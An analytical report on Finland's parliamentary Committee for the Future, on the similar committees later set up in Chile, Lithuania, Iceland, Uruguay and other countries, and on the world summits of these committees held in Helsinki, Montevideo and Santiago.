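# Finland's Committee for the Future as an International Model

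## What the Finnish committee does and what counts as a committee like it

The Committee for the Future is a standing committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's single-chamber parliament of 200 members. It considers how technology, the climate, the population and world politics may change Finland over the coming decades. The Eduskunta set it up as a temporary committee in 1993, when no other parliament had one, and made it permanent in 2000. Parliaments in Chile, Lithuania, Iceland, Uruguay and elsewhere have since created committees with similar names, and since 2022 these committees have met at world summits. It is hard to tell from the dates alone how much the Finnish committee influenced the later ones. A committee with the same name may do different work, while one called a technology committee may do similar work.

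The committee's method is strategic foresight, the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. It uses scenarios and trend scanning to consider how a country might prepare for those futures, whereas forecasting tries to predict what will happen. Anticipatory governance goes further by building foresight into how a state makes its decisions. A futures committee is a parliamentary committee whose main task is to examine long-term developments. Its existence is evidence of foresight but only possibly of anticipatory governance, because a parliament can publish scenarios for years without influencing any law.

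### Origin

*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, a comparative study of parliamentary futures bodies, traces the Finnish committee to a few members of parliament with scientific backgrounds. Martti Tiuri, a professor at the Helsinki University of Technology, entered parliament in 1983 and chaired Tutkas, an association of researchers and members of parliament founded in 1970. He wanted parliament to use technology assessment, the study of how a new technology may affect society, to advise lawmakers. Eero Paloheimo, a radical ecologist with a doctorate from the same university, entered parliament in 1987 and said openly that he had done so to curb its short-termism. By 1992 he had collected signatures from 167 of the 200 members for a motion on a parliamentary futures unit, a record for a private member's motion.

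Parliament's senior officials and some leading politicians opposed the idea. They argued that existing committees could do foresight, that the new body would contribute nothing to the basic work of lawmaking, and that a committee covering every subject might intrude on the work of the others. But events strengthened Paloheimo's case. The collapse of the Soviet Union had pushed Finland's export economy into its worst recession, the country applied to join the European Union in 1992, and many members could see that the old assumptions no longer held.

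The motion asked for a constitutional duty on every government to report on long-term challenges. The Constitutional Law Committee advised the Eduskunta to reject it, but the Eduskunta turned it into a resolution and passed it. A report was easy to accept because a government report of this type never led to a vote of confidence and took nothing from any other committee. For the same reason, it gave the new committee little influence over legislation. The first report arrived in 1993, and the Eduskunta formed a temporary committee to answer it, then did so again after the elections of 1995 and 1999. In 2000 a broad cross-party majority made the committee permanent, again against the Constitutional Law Committee's advice.

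### How the committee works

The committee has seventeen members, the usual number in the Eduskunta, and the parties nominate them. Its counterpart in the cabinet is the prime minister. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page describes the committee's main task as preparing parliament's reply to the Government Report on the Future, the long-term report that each government delivers at least once in its term. A foreign parliament cannot copy this part of the model alone, because its government must be willing to write the report.

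The committee's most recent reply, the Parliament of Finland's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), illustrates the procedure. The government now reports in two parts, and the first part of the current report sets out four scenarios for the world in 2045. Sixteen other committees could comment on it, and seven did. In autumn 2025 the Committee for the Future heard experts on the quality of the government's foresight. It then chose seven themes for further hearings in spring 2026, including the Arctic, the fairness of the green transition, and the threats and opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI). The experts thought the report met the main criteria of strategic foresight: a long horizon, explicit treatment of uncertainty, and scenarios. Many also complained that it gave no probabilities, which made it hard for decision-makers to set priorities.

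One detail in the reply is evidence that the committee has influence in Finland. All the ministries prepared the report jointly, as work for civil servants, because the Eduskunta had asked for this in resolutions that came out of the committee's previous reply in 2022. The committee can thus change how the government does foresight, which is a smaller influence than changing what the government does. The reply also calls the exchange between government and parliament a political innovation and says many other countries have modelled their own on it, but it doesn't name those countries, and the committee is praising an arrangement it takes part in.

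The committee devotes most of its effort to projects it chooses itself, and it considers the power to set its own agenda one of its main strengths. Its publications have covered genetic engineering, Russia as a neighbour, a trial of crowdsourcing for an off-road traffic law, and humanoid robots up to the 2040s. Its mandate formally includes technology assessment. In April 2021 it invited Muskie and Saara, two characters generated with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to a meeting to discuss the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. It also gives statements to other committees on the budget and on government reports. Since 2017 it has received a government report once each electoral term on how the 2030 Agenda is being carried out.

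*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* describes Finland's Committee for the Future as closer to an academic seminar than to an ordinary parliamentary committee. In its account, members pick the subject, party discipline is weak, and they look decades ahead and produce a long report, often with outside experts as co-authors. The committee does not routinely scrutinise bills, whereas an ordinary committee receives a bill from the government, hears the interested organisations and divides more or less along party lines, on a timetable set by others. The study treats these as two ideal types, anticipatory governance and "standard" legislative politics. Because it based the first type largely on the Finnish case, any other body that fits the type will bear some resemblance to Finland's committee by definition.

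Any influence such work has is mostly indirect. Members may carry what they learn into their party groups and other committees, or a ministry may take up a report, though often nobody does. In October 2026 the committee released an audiobook of its 2025 report on social media and the digital lives of children and families. Lotta Hamari, the Social Democrat who chairs the steering group behind it, said that parliament, and this committee in particular, publishes much useful material that tends to get little attention, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026).

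### The 2026 proposal for a stronger right

In a memo of 2 June 2026, *Tulevaisuusvaliokunnan vireillepano-oikeus* (Parliament of Finland, 2026), the committee's secretariat pointed out that the plenary takes up the committee's business only six times in an electoral term: twice for the 2030 Agenda report and twice for each of the two parts of the Government Report on the Future. The projects on which the committee spends most of its time have no way to reach the plenary. The secretariat therefore asked that the committee be given the right to bring matters to the plenary on its own initiative.

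Only two Finnish committees, the audit committee and the intelligence oversight committee, may report to the plenary on a subject they have chosen themselves, according to *Asian vireilletulosta eduskunnassa, valiokunnan aloiteoikeus* (Manninen 2026), a legal memo for the Speaker's Council. The Eduskunta can then vote on the statements that the report proposes. Any committee may ask a ministry for an account of a matter in its field, and the Speaker's Council may let the plenary debate that account, but the Eduskunta makes no decision on it. The secretariat argued that foresight requires the same right of initiative as oversight. The parallel is loose, because the audit committee's right rests on a constitutional duty to inform parliament of significant findings about the state's finances, whereas Paloheimo's 1992 request for a constitutional clause resulted in a resolution instead.

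The request has made some progress. On 16 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Pöytäkirja PmNP 67/2026 vp* (2026), the Speaker's Council authorised parliament's secretary general to start drafting a change to the rules of procedure that would give the committee this right. The committee's powers stay the same unless the Eduskunta adopts the change. Since the 1990s, the model available to other parliaments has been the weaker version of the committee, which is free to set its own agenda but has almost no means of forcing a decision.

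### Why the counts differ

Estimates of how many parliaments have something similar run from half a dozen to more than a dozen, mostly because definitions differ. The broadest definition comes from the United Nations Development Programme and is quoted in *Future-focused research*, by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the Geneva-based world organisation of national parliaments. It covers any parliamentary body "responsible for issues related to anticipating and prospecting the future", whatever its name, so a great many bodies could qualify.

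Finland's foreign ministry asked its embassies what parliaments did about foresight, so that the Committee for the Future would know whom to invite to the first summit. The Parliament of Finland's *World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2022* (2022) reports that the study covered about 80 countries and found some futures work in 43 parliaments. The Finns were looking for bodies of elected members, not civil servants or experts, with a permanent mandate to consider a broad range of questions about the future. From the study and some follow-up enquiries, they recognised six futures committees abroad, in Brazil, Chile, Iceland, Lithuania, the Philippines and Uruguay. They judged eight more committees to be near equivalents under other names, in Austria, Canada, Estonia, France, Japan, Poland, Thailand and Vietnam. The Finnish committee added that these criteria suited its own purpose and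 that others might choose different ones.

*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* uses different criteria. It requires the direct involvement of members of parliament and a specific remit to assess long-term challenges to society, and it identifies eight committees, including Finland's, and two research centres. The longest list is in *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* (Aceituno, 2025), published on the United Nations University website. It counts at least 14 "Committees for the Future or equivalent foresight bodies" in operation.

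| | Ministry's study, Parliament of Finland | *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* | Aceituno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for inclusion | Elected members, broad remit, permanent mandate | Direct involvement of members, specific long-term remit | None stated |
| Estonia | Near equivalent | Borderline, included | Included |
| South Korea | Not named | Borderline, included | Included |
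| Canada's industry and technology committee | Near equivalent | Not included | Not included |
| Scotland's Futures Forum | Not named | Excluded as sub-national | Included |
| Result | Six committees and eight near equivalents, all abroad | Eight committees and two research centres | "At least 14"; 13 marked active |

The first two lists exclude committees that deal only with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Finns excluded them because the goals run only to 2030, which is a short horizon for futures work, and because these committees are given a list of 17 subjects, when the point of the Finnish model is that members draw up the list themselves. The exclusion has not been applied strictly. The Philippine Senate's committee has a remit centred on the 2030 Agenda, yet it appears in all three counts, apparently because it has "Futures Thinking" in its title and pays special attention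 to the next generation. Finland's committee handles the 2030 Agenda too. The deciding factor seems to be whether members may look beyond the goals.

Estonia and South Korea have research institutes inside their parliaments. Estonia's Foresight Centre, created by an act of 2016, belongs to the parliament's chancellery and runs three to five projects a year. Members of parliament help lead each project alongside officials and academics, but a council of five experts approves the centre's work plan. South Korea's National Assembly Futures Institute dates from 2018. The parliamentary parties recommend the experts on its board, and its researchers are all senior specialists. According to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, two successive Speakers wanted a futures committee but settled for an institute when members and the finance ministry objected. Both institutes practise foresight,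 perhaps with more expertise than a committee could have. But neither has a group of politicians who decide for themselves what to study, which the Finnish committee regards as its chief strength. The Inter-Parliamentary Union sensibly classes the institutes as research units, separate from the committees.

Canada is a harder case for the ministry's approach. The Finns included the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology because of its broad mandate. For later summits, the Canadians proposed subjects such as supply chains, rural broadband and the security of critical infrastructure, which one would expect from an industry committee with an interest in the future. The researchers left out committees on technology, science and innovation because they keep to one area of policy and deal with the long term only in part. Their stricter rule is better for a study of Finnish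 influence, because an industry committee that occasionally looks ahead can be explained without the Finnish example.

Even when two lists include the same country, they may include different committees. Austria's entry at the 2022 summit was the lower house's Committee for Research, Innovation and Digitalisation. The researchers instead counted the Committee for Innovation, Technology and the Future, which the upper house, the Bundesrat, set up in 2015.

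That second Austrian committee probably explains an oddity in the table accompanying Aceituno's article. The table lists Austria's committee, active since 2015, and a German one with virtually the same name and the same year, in the "Bundesrat", marked as failed. Germany's upper house is also called the Bundesrat, and the German entry looks like a duplicate of the Austrian one. Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, twice considered and rejected a futures committee, because the existing committees feared a "supercommittee" above them. The South Korean row is also doubtful, since it gives a "Parliamentary Foresight Commission" of 2020 where the other sources describe the institute of 2018.

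The German row does not affect the number of active bodies, which is 13 in the table and 14 in the text. Two of the 13 are of a different type. Scotland's forum serves a regional parliament, and the British entry is an informal cross-party group. Excluding them leaves 11, the researchers' ten plus Paraguay, whose congress founded its committee in 2022. Two of the 11 are research institutes, so nine are futures committees in the strict sense, Finland's and eight abroad. This number changes over time. The Icelandic and Philippine committees were both temporary when the researchers examined them, and Argentina's Senate created a futures commission in 2019 that lasted only a few months.

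## Committees in Chile, Lithuania, Iceland and Uruguay

Before the first summit, the Finnish committee asked each of its guests for a written introduction with some facts about the committee, examples of its work and topics for later meetings. The Parliament of Finland (2022) printed the replies, which are the best evidence of what the founders of the later committees intended. The guests were writing for a Finnish host, so it was easy to praise Finland, and nobody had asked them about their failures. Even so, the four accounts differ a good deal in how much they credit Finland. The table draws on them and on *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*.

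| | Chile | Lithuania | Iceland | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2011 or 2012 | December 2020 | 2018 under the prime minister; in parliament from 2021 | Law of 2017; at work from 2021 |
| Members | 5 senators | 19 at first, later 16 | 11 | 15, from both chambers |
| Legal standing | Permanent Senate committee | Committee under parliament's statute | Temporary clause in the law on procedure | Special committee under its own law |
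| Main work | Bills, expert groups, public events | National strategy, reforms, draft laws | Scenarios and opinions, no bills | Reports on the future |
| Finland in its own account | The model | Not named | "To a large extent a role model" | One of several cases studied |

### Chile

Chile's senators describe their committee as "emulating Finland's Future Committee". They say Guido Girardi, then president of the Senate, founded it with four colleagues, including Francisco Chahuán, who was chairing it by 2022. They give 2011 as the year it was created, but their list of members begins in March 2012 and shows Chahuán serving since the committee was founded that year. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* dates the committee to April 2012. The senators probably agreed to create it in 2011 and first met in 2012. By 2011, Finland's committee had been permanent for more than a decade.

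Chile's senators changed much of what they copied from Finland. The Committee on Challenges of the Future, Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation is one of the Senate's 24 permanent legislative committees, so it receives bills, which the Finnish committee does not. In 2022 it was considering bills on digital platforms and on editing the human genome. The committee's account of its work mentions no government report on the future that it must respond to. Winners of the national science prize, academics, business experts and people from youth groups attend as permanent guests. Between 2018 and 2022, more than 600 scientists and experts worked in 15 groups on fields where Chile has some advantage, including green mining and native fish farming.

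Congreso Futuro, the committee's annual science congress, is free to the public. The Senate has run it since 2011 with the government, the Chilean Academy of Sciences, universities and a foundation. Its first eleven editions featured more than 800 speakers, including 19 Nobel laureates. The organisers took it beyond the capital in 2016 and planned the January 2023 edition for every region of the country, including Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The congress gives the senators a public platform that the Finnish committee lacks, since Finland has no equivalent event and the committee's reports get little notice.

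The committee also helped create Chile's science ministry, though accounts of its role vary. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* describes the committee as being behind the ministry. According to the senators, the government introduced the bill in March 2017 and the committee worked on it. The IPU's *Proactive parliaments*, a set of short case studies, credits the committee with two provisions in the 2018 law: a council to present long-term national strategies and an interministerial body to coordinate science policy. The ministry opened in October 2019. It is more believable that the committee amended the bill than that it was behind the ministry, and amending the bill is still a real result because the changes are visible in the text.

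The committee's influence on AI policy is less clear. One of the 15 expert groups argued that Chile urgently needed a national AI strategy, and the committee sent the group's paper to the government. The senators report that this paper, like others on green hydrogen and a space programme, became national policy. They don't specify what the government took from it, or whether officials had already begun work on a strategy.

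The firmest result is Chile's 2021 amendment to Article 19, number 1, of its constitution. It protects people's mental integrity as neurotechnology (devices that connect directly with the nervous system) advances. The committee had worked on the reform with experts from Chilean universities and with the Morningside Group, 25 specialists in neuroscience, law and ethics. None of the other three committees reports anything comparable, and Finland's committee could not have handled such a reform. Chile's strongest achievement therefore owes more to the senators' changes to the Finnish design than to the design itself.

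Another of the committee's groups, with more than 80 members including former ministers, set out in 2022 to propose a permanent institution for strategic foresight within the Chilean state. The IPU later reported that the committee was reviewing a bill for an Agency for Strategic Futures, which would work independently of the government of the day. In May 2025, in slides for a meeting on anticipatory governance, ParlAmericas (2025), a network of parliaments in the Americas, called the committee a regional leader. Both descriptions predate the Congress that began in March 2026. As a permanent committee, it should carry over into the new Congress, but these sources can't establish how the new Senate treats it or what became of the agency bill.

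### Lithuania

The Seimas, Lithuania's parliament, established its Committee for the Future on 23 December 2020. The committee shares its name with Finland's, but in its account of the founding it mentions no foreign model. It cites a domestic need for a long-term political culture and a foresight system shared by all policy areas. The IPU writes that Finland's example inspired the committees of this kind that parliaments have set up since 2010. It includes Lithuania's among its cases but offers no specific evidence for it. The founders very probably knew of the Finnish committee, but how much they took from it is much harder to establish than for Chile.

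Some features of the Lithuanian committee are clearly local. The Seimas allocates its seats in proportion to the size of the party groups, and its members may also sit on another committee, which the rules otherwise allow only for members of the European Affairs Committee. In 2022 the members came from 14 other committees, all except those for legal and foreign affairs. This overlap may reduce the kind of rivalry with established committees that the founders of Finland's committee faced, because most of the Seimas's other committees have a member on this one.

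Lithuania's committee has stronger formal powers than Finland's. The statute of the Seimas gives it eight areas of activity, including innovation, migration and the modernisation of the state. It coordinates the country's long-term vision, checks that the government carries out long-term strategies, and may draft laws on strategic reforms. It also sat on the bodies that prepared Lithuania 2050, the national long-term strategy. This let it influence the strategy earlier than it could have by replying to a finished government report, but it also makes the committee somewhat less independent when judging how well the strategy works.

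Lithuania's committee counted 58 meetings in its first three full parliamentary sessions, along with 37 debates with policymakers, academics and social partners, and 10 with counterparts abroad. The laws it worked on are better evidence of its influence than these measures of effort. The committee lists amendments that brought foresight into the Law on Strategic Governance, and it led parliament's work on a law to combine official statistics and other public data on one platform. In December 2021 the full Seimas adopted the committee's resolution on digital transformation and digital sovereignty. The Finnish committee, by comparison, is still asking for the right to bring a subject of its own choosing before the plenary.

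The IPU gives one case in which a ministry responded to Lithuania's committee. In May 2022 the committee adopted a resolution on energy independence that called for more renewable energy, such as green hydrogen and biomethane, and set out measures for three ministries. The energy ministry responded with a plan to make public buildings and facilities more energy-efficient by 2030. Few of these committees can show a documented reply. But making public buildings more efficient is quite different from developing hydrogen, and three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the ministry already had strong reasons to seek energy independence. The resolution may have shaped the plan or only given the ministry an occasion to present it.

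Lithuania's committee continued after the October 2024 election with slightly fewer members. It had 18 in July 2024 under the Seimas' *Dėl Lietuvos Respublikos Seimo 2020 m. lapkričio 17 d. nutarimo Nr. XIV-12* (2024), a resolution on committee sizes. The Seimas' *Dėl Lietuvos Respublikos Seimo 2024 m. lapkričio 19 d. nutarimo Nr. XV-14* (2025), a draft revision of the new parliament's committee sizes, lists it with 16. Only the European Affairs Committee, with 23, is larger. In a January 2026 press release, the Seimas announced a discussion of a white paper on Lithuania's "futures ecosystem", with Arūnas Augustinaitis, an adviser to the committee, among the moderators. He was already an adviser to the committee in 2022, so it kept some of its expertise after the change of parliament.

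### Iceland

Iceland is the clearest case of a country deliberately learning from Finland. In 2018 the prime minister appointed a Future Committee of 11 members of parliament. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* explains that it sat under the prime minister's office because a place in the Althingi, Iceland's parliament, would have required a change in the law. The Althingi changed the law in 2021 and chose the members of a new committee that December, after an election. The committee first met on 28 January 2022.

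Two months later ten of the eleven members travelled to Helsinki. They spent one day with the Finnish committee and another with the officials and academics who work on the Government Report on the Future. According to the committee's report, *Skýrsla framtíðarnefndar fyrir árin 2022 og 2023* (Althingi, 2024), Finland's committee was largely the model for Iceland's, and the members wanted to learn how it worked. They then adopted one of its procedures for a study of the green transition up to 2040. Two consultants from the Icelandic Centre for Future Studies interviewed experts, held a workshop on the forces driving change, and built scenarios from the results. The committee notes that its Finnish counterpart works in the same way.

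Iceland kept the Finnish rule that a futures committee receives no bills, though other committees may ask for its opinion. But its committee has less freedom to set its agenda than Finland's, because the law confines it to four subjects: technological change, long-term changes in how people treat nature, population change, and automation. Iceland's law also does more to ensure party balance. Every party in parliament has a seat, the opposition has at least five, and the chair passes each year between government and opposition. Logi Einarsson of the Social Democratic Alliance, an opposition member, was the first chair.

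The Icelandic committee did not manage to establish a similar exchange with its own government. After the visit, the chair sent the prime minister a memo that described how the Finnish government and parliament work together and urged Iceland to consider something similar. The committee's report for 2022 and 2023 mentions the memo but no answer. It also notes that Finland's committee has a broad remit and the money to pursue the projects it prefers. A submission to the Althingi on the bill that created Iceland's committee had pointed out that funding was certain only for that year. It suggested making the committee temporary at first, perhaps for one parliamentary term, so that members could gain experience before writing permanent rules.

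Much of the committee's work since then has concerned AI. In 2023 it heard from philosophers and computer specialists on ethics, democracy and recent technical progress, and on 1 December it opened a seminar series, "AI and democracy". Parliament streamed the seminars live, and viewers could send in questions. According to the IPU, the committee also reviewed the government's action plan on AI. At the request of the prime minister's office, it gave a unanimous opinion on Iceland's report to the United Nations about the Sustainable Development Goals. This suggests that the government found the committee useful to consult, but it doesn't show whether any plan changed afterwards.

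*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* had judged that broad support might carry Iceland's temporary committee past the next election, and it did, for a limited time. Two days before the election of 30 November 2024, the president signed the Althingi's *Lög um breytingu á lögum um þingsköp Alþingis, nr. 55/1991* (2024), an amendment to the law on parliamentary procedure. It required the incoming parliament to elect a future committee, but only to serve until 31 December 2025. The previous committee had been given a whole term. Without a further extension, the committee that most openly followed Finland's lost its legal basis at the end of 2025, four years after the Althingi first chose its members.

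### Uruguay

All parties in Uruguay voted for a law on the subject, Law 19.509. The Special Futures Committee's account dates the law to July 2017 in one place and to 2019 in another. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the same account, written in August 2022, refers to five years of preparation. The committee began work in 2021, with 4 senators and 11 members of the lower house.

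The account of Uruguay's committee comes from Lydia Garrido Luzardo, its adviser on methods, and is mostly about method. Finland appears in a list of places whose experience Uruguay studied, along with Canada, Chile, England, Korea, New Zealand and Scotland. The committee took its approach, which UNESCO calls futures literacy, from UNESCO rather than from any parliament. Futures literacy is the skill of noticing the assumptions about the future behind present decisions, so that people can question them. A UNESCO university chair in Uruguay guides the work, the United Nations Development Programme provides a technical secretariat, and the World Bank provides support.

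Uruguay's committee works with a large standing advisory group of universities, research institutes, business chambers, trade unions and think tanks, which meets monthly, according to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*. Finland's committee also consults widely, and received statements from 1,105 organisations and individuals between 2015 and 2019, but it chooses its experts separately for each subject.

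In Uruguay, parliament rather than the government produces the Report on the Future. The committee therefore does not depend on a willing government, the part of the Finnish model that Iceland could not reproduce. The drawback is that ministers may have no duty to respond, since the committee's account mentions none.

It is unclear how often the report should appear. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* describes an annual report, which the General Assembly (the two chambers together) presents on the Day of the Future, the last Monday of September. The committee itself describes its main task as producing one report per legislative term. Its early practice was closer to the second description. From 2021 it put its main effort into a single report on the future of work, due in March 2023. More than 50 experts took part, and the plan included workshops, an open online consultation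 and a Delphi survey, in which specialists answer several rounds of questions and see one another's replies between rounds. By August 2022 the committee had issued two publications and was preparing a third. The committee names no law or government decision that followed from them.

There is little evidence of the committee's present status. Three months into the new legislature of 2025, a ParlAmericas presentation listed it as active, building skills and working on subjects such as AI and democracy. The slide may describe the new legislature's committee or simply repeat what the old one did. A special committee is less secure than a permanent one, so the new members may not have set it up again, though the law behind it would give them a reason to.

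### Indirect copying

The Scottish Parliament was the first legislature known to have borrowed from the Finnish model. It set up the Futures Forum in 2005 so that members of parliament and outside experts could discuss long-term problems without regard to party. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* describes the forum, in a footnote, as very much inspired by the Finnish committee.

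In 2013 the Brazilian Senate passed a resolution creating a Committee on the Senate of the Future, which Senator Cristovam Buarque had proposed. The committee's account cites Chile's committee, itself modelled on Finland's, as its inspiration and does not mention Finland. Brazil also adopted two features that Chile had added to the Finnish model, a public congress and work on legislation. The Brazilian committee held its own Congress of the Future in December 2016, and a hearing on the future of towns led it to propose a bill on pilot projects in urban transport. Chile may not have been the only influence, because the Wilson Center, an American research institute, took Brazilian members of parliament to the United States and Europe between 2011 and 2013 to study innovation policy.

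Two of the influences Uruguay listed, Chile and Scotland, had themselves drawn on Finland, so Finnish ideas could have reached Montevideo through either of them as well as directly. Founders can acknowledge only the influences they noticed, so they may miss one that came indirectly, as in Brazil. They may also exaggerate an influence, since naming a famous forerunner can give a new committee standing.

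The committees' accounts are more reliable on design and activity than on policy effects, because readers can check statutes, membership lists, and records of meetings and reports. Paraguay's Senate added an advisory committee on science and the future in late 2023. By the IPU's count, the committee received 28 bills and government policies for review in its 2023–2024 session and gave opinions on 9. These figures are unusually exact, but they don't show whether the opinions changed any senator's vote. To find out, one would have to compare the bills before and after the committee reviewed them, or read what ministries had planned before they received its advice.

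## The world summits in Helsinki, Montevideo and Santiago

Finland's Committee for the Future brought its foreign counterparts together for the first time in Helsinki in October 2022. Uruguay's parliament hosted the second World Summit in 2023 and Chile's Senate hosted the third in 2025, both with the IPU as co-organiser. The agendas and closing texts record who met and what they agreed to ask for. Finland ran only the first meeting, so comparing these documents over time can also show what others kept or dropped from it.

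### Helsinki, October 2022

The Finnish committee had talked for several parliamentary terms about getting to know similar committees. It made a definite plan in autumn 2019, while discussing its goals for the new term, according to the proceedings the Parliament of Finland published after the summit. By the time the guests arrived, the pandemic and Russia's attack on Ukraine had convinced the organisers that elected members, as well as ministers and futurists, should be discussing events of that size. Most of the committee's seven aims were modest, such as finding out who did this work and exchanging methods. But the committee also began to promote its own model openly, aiming to encourage parliaments to form new futures committees and to offer the summit as a format that others could host.

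The Finns invited the 14 committees they had identified from the foreign ministry's study, then added a fifteenth when Paraguay's congress founded one. Japan and France did not take part, and Brazil's senators cancelled at the last minute, which left 12 guests. The Finns counted ten as present in person, apparently including Thailand, whose members joined by video while officials and experts sat in the hall. The Philippine and Vietnamese committees took part only by video. The Finns had chosen the guests because they resembled the Finnish committee, so the resemblance is not evidence that the model had spread.

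Introductions took up most of the first day. Jerome Glenn, who leads the Millennium Project, an international foresight network, gave the keynote speech on 15 global challenges. He argued that humanity already has answers to them but that zero-sum rivalry between states prevents a common policy. He proposed a United Nations "Futures Lab" for pooling knowledge, to which the committees could contribute. Pupils from the European School of Helsinki described their worries about the environment, social media and the war, and received a standing ovation.

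The day ended with a demonstration by the futurist Risto Linturi, who had combined three AI applications. The first wrote a speech for the summit, the second animated and voiced a human-looking woman who delivered it, and the third generated the changing pictures behind her. The speech called for fast joint action and legislation to reduce reliance on fossil fuels and move towards a circular economy. The Finnish committee found the speaker completely realistic. Linturi told the members that such tools were already cheap, so people would soon be able to hold video conversations with AIs in any language and use them as personal assistants or to influence others. He thought decisions made in the 2020s would settle whether users could see and choose the values in these services, or whether companies and governments would build in their own.

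Each committee could propose topics for later summits, and the proposals show how differently the committees understood their work. Finland asked how people could still get reliable information when algorithms owned by companies or governments filter it. The Philippines proposed the "futures" of water, food, cities and health, among others. Uruguay suggested the future of work and Brazil the Amazon. Poland's committee argued that countries must coordinate their rules on AI because developers build the main models on data from many countries and apply them in dozens more. Austria's two topics, renewable fuels and digital sovereignty, look more like ordinary party business than foresight. They repeated motions that the Freedom Party and the Social Democrats had put before its committee, and the governing coalition had already deferred the one on fuels.

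Lithuania's committee wrote that futures thinking was still new to parliaments and lacked both a conceptual basis and a practical agenda. It wanted every later meeting to discuss the purpose of futures committees. Iceland asked for a shared website with a common vocabulary and examples of good practice.

The Parliament of Finland's *Joint Statement* (2022), which closed the summit, lists 13 committees, including the host. In it, the participants encourage the creation of new futures committees and other ways of supporting future-oriented decisions in parliaments. They agree to hold a summit every October and to choose the next host at each one. Any futures committee may host, and the host may set the agenda freely and invite any other futures committee. The participants also encourage one another to stay in touch between summits.

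Apart from general encouragement, these undertakings concern only future meetings. Nobody promised to change anything at home, contribute money or report on progress, so outsiders can check only the promise about dates. The statement does not present Finland's committee as a model and mentions Finland only as the meeting place and in the list of participants.

The delegates discussed where futures committees were missing. The ministry's study had found none in Africa, though the Finns did not know whether it had overlooked any. The Parliament of Finland's press release the next day, *The Committees of the Future to cooperate regularly* (2022), left out this caveat and reported that African parliaments had no such committees yet. Other delegates observed that the most powerful countries seemed to have none either. The participants decided to send their statement to every parliament in the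 world in the hope of changing this. They also agreed that they needed a common website, but could not decide at the meeting who would run it or pay for it.

Uruguay offered to host the next summit, with Chile as backup, according to Glenn's account in the Millennium Project's *Finland Mini Trip Report* (2022). Lithuania's committee planned to hold its own gathering before then, "The Future of the World Congress", in Vilnius on 12–13 May 2023 for futures committees, parliamentary research services and experts. The draft themes included war and peace and the use of foresight methods in parliaments.

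The Vilnius congress seems to have gone ahead. *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (Garrido Luzardo, 2023), a set of slides on how Uruguay prepared its summit, lists participation in a parliamentary congress in Lithuania around that time. The Uruguayan organisers had also met Chilean colleagues at Congreso Futuro in January. So at least some of the committees stayed in touch during the first year, as they had agreed.

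### Montevideo, September 2023

Uruguay's organisers wanted to open the summit to all parliaments, with or without a futures committee. They presented the idea at an IPU webinar in December 2022, and the IPU joined as co-organiser around March 2023. On 27 June the IPU and Uruguay's parliament sent a joint invitation to parliamentary Speakers. Most national parliaments would not have qualified under the Finnish criteria, but the concept note, the IPU's *Trayendo el futuro al presente* (2023), invited members and staff from any of them, up to four from each.

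The organisers had hoped for just over 100 members from 50 parliaments. The outcome document, the IPU's *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023), reports more than 300 parliamentarians, experts and practitioners from 70 parliaments. The IPU's *Committees of the Future* (2024), a concept note for a panel, reports more than 200 parliamentarians from "some 70 countries". These figures are compatible if about a third of the 300 were experts and staff. One of Garrido Luzardo's slides lists 300 parliamentarians, probably by mistake, since another lists 300 "parliamentarians and experts".

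The figure of 70 parliaments also appears in *Concludes the II World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2023) by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. But International IDEA had signed an agreement to support the event, so it was hardly an independent observer, and the outcome document doesn't list the delegations. Seventy is plausible as an approximation. Most of those parliaments had no futures committee, by any count of such committees.

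The theme was democracy and AI. The first working morning included a round table with representatives of Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the Latin American online marketplace Mercado Libre, according to the Parliament of Uruguay's agenda, *II Cumbre Mundial de Comisiones de Futuros 2023* (2023). In the afternoon Glenn spoke about rules and safeguards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the outcome document describes as AI that could solve new problems on its own in ways beyond human abilities. The next day Dragoş Tudorache, who had helped steer the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, joined a panel on regulation and parliaments' use of AI. Aino-Kaisa Pekonen, chair of the Finnish committee, was one of five discussants on another panel. About 150 people took part in 14 workshops, some on the possible effects of AGI and others on the skills parliaments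 need for anticipatory governance.

The outcome document is much longer than the Helsinki statement and far more specific about AI. The participants wrote of AGI that "many experts believe this is possible within five years". They asked parliaments to consider national AI strategies with rules for both existing AI and AGI, and to work with the UN Secretary-General's office on a UN convention. *AI in parliaments*, a press report from the summit in The Federal, states that India's four delegates had wanted a global framework for AI comparable to an arms treaty. Their position may be one source of the convention proposal, though the document doesn't attribute its proposals to particular delegations.

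The document also strengthens the appeal for futures committees. In it, the participants "call on parliaments to consider establishing permanent Committees of the Future" with the necessary resources and mandate. The Helsinki text did not mention permanence or resources. However, the appeal is only for parliaments to consider the idea. The participants also called on the IPU to foster such committees and to include the subject in its own debates.

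The committees' language also changed. In Helsinki they had written of "future-orientation" in decision-making, while the Montevideo text refers throughout to anticipatory governance, futures literacy and the "use of the future", terms familiar from Uruguay's committee and its UNESCO-inspired methods. Lithuania had already used "anticipatory governance" in its proposals for Helsinki, but the committees were now developing a common language that drew little on Finland's.

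### Santiago, January 2025

Chile had offered to host a summit in 2024, but the meeting took place on 13–14 January 2025, to coincide with Congreso Futuro. The programme, *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (IPU, 2025), assigned the first day to that event and only the second to the summit itself. In its practical notes for participants, the IPU opened the meeting to all its member parliaments, particularly those that had a futures committee or were thinking of creating one. Each could send two parliamentarians, and the room held 100 people. The outcome document gives no attendance figure, but the summit itself must have been much smaller than the one in Montevideo.

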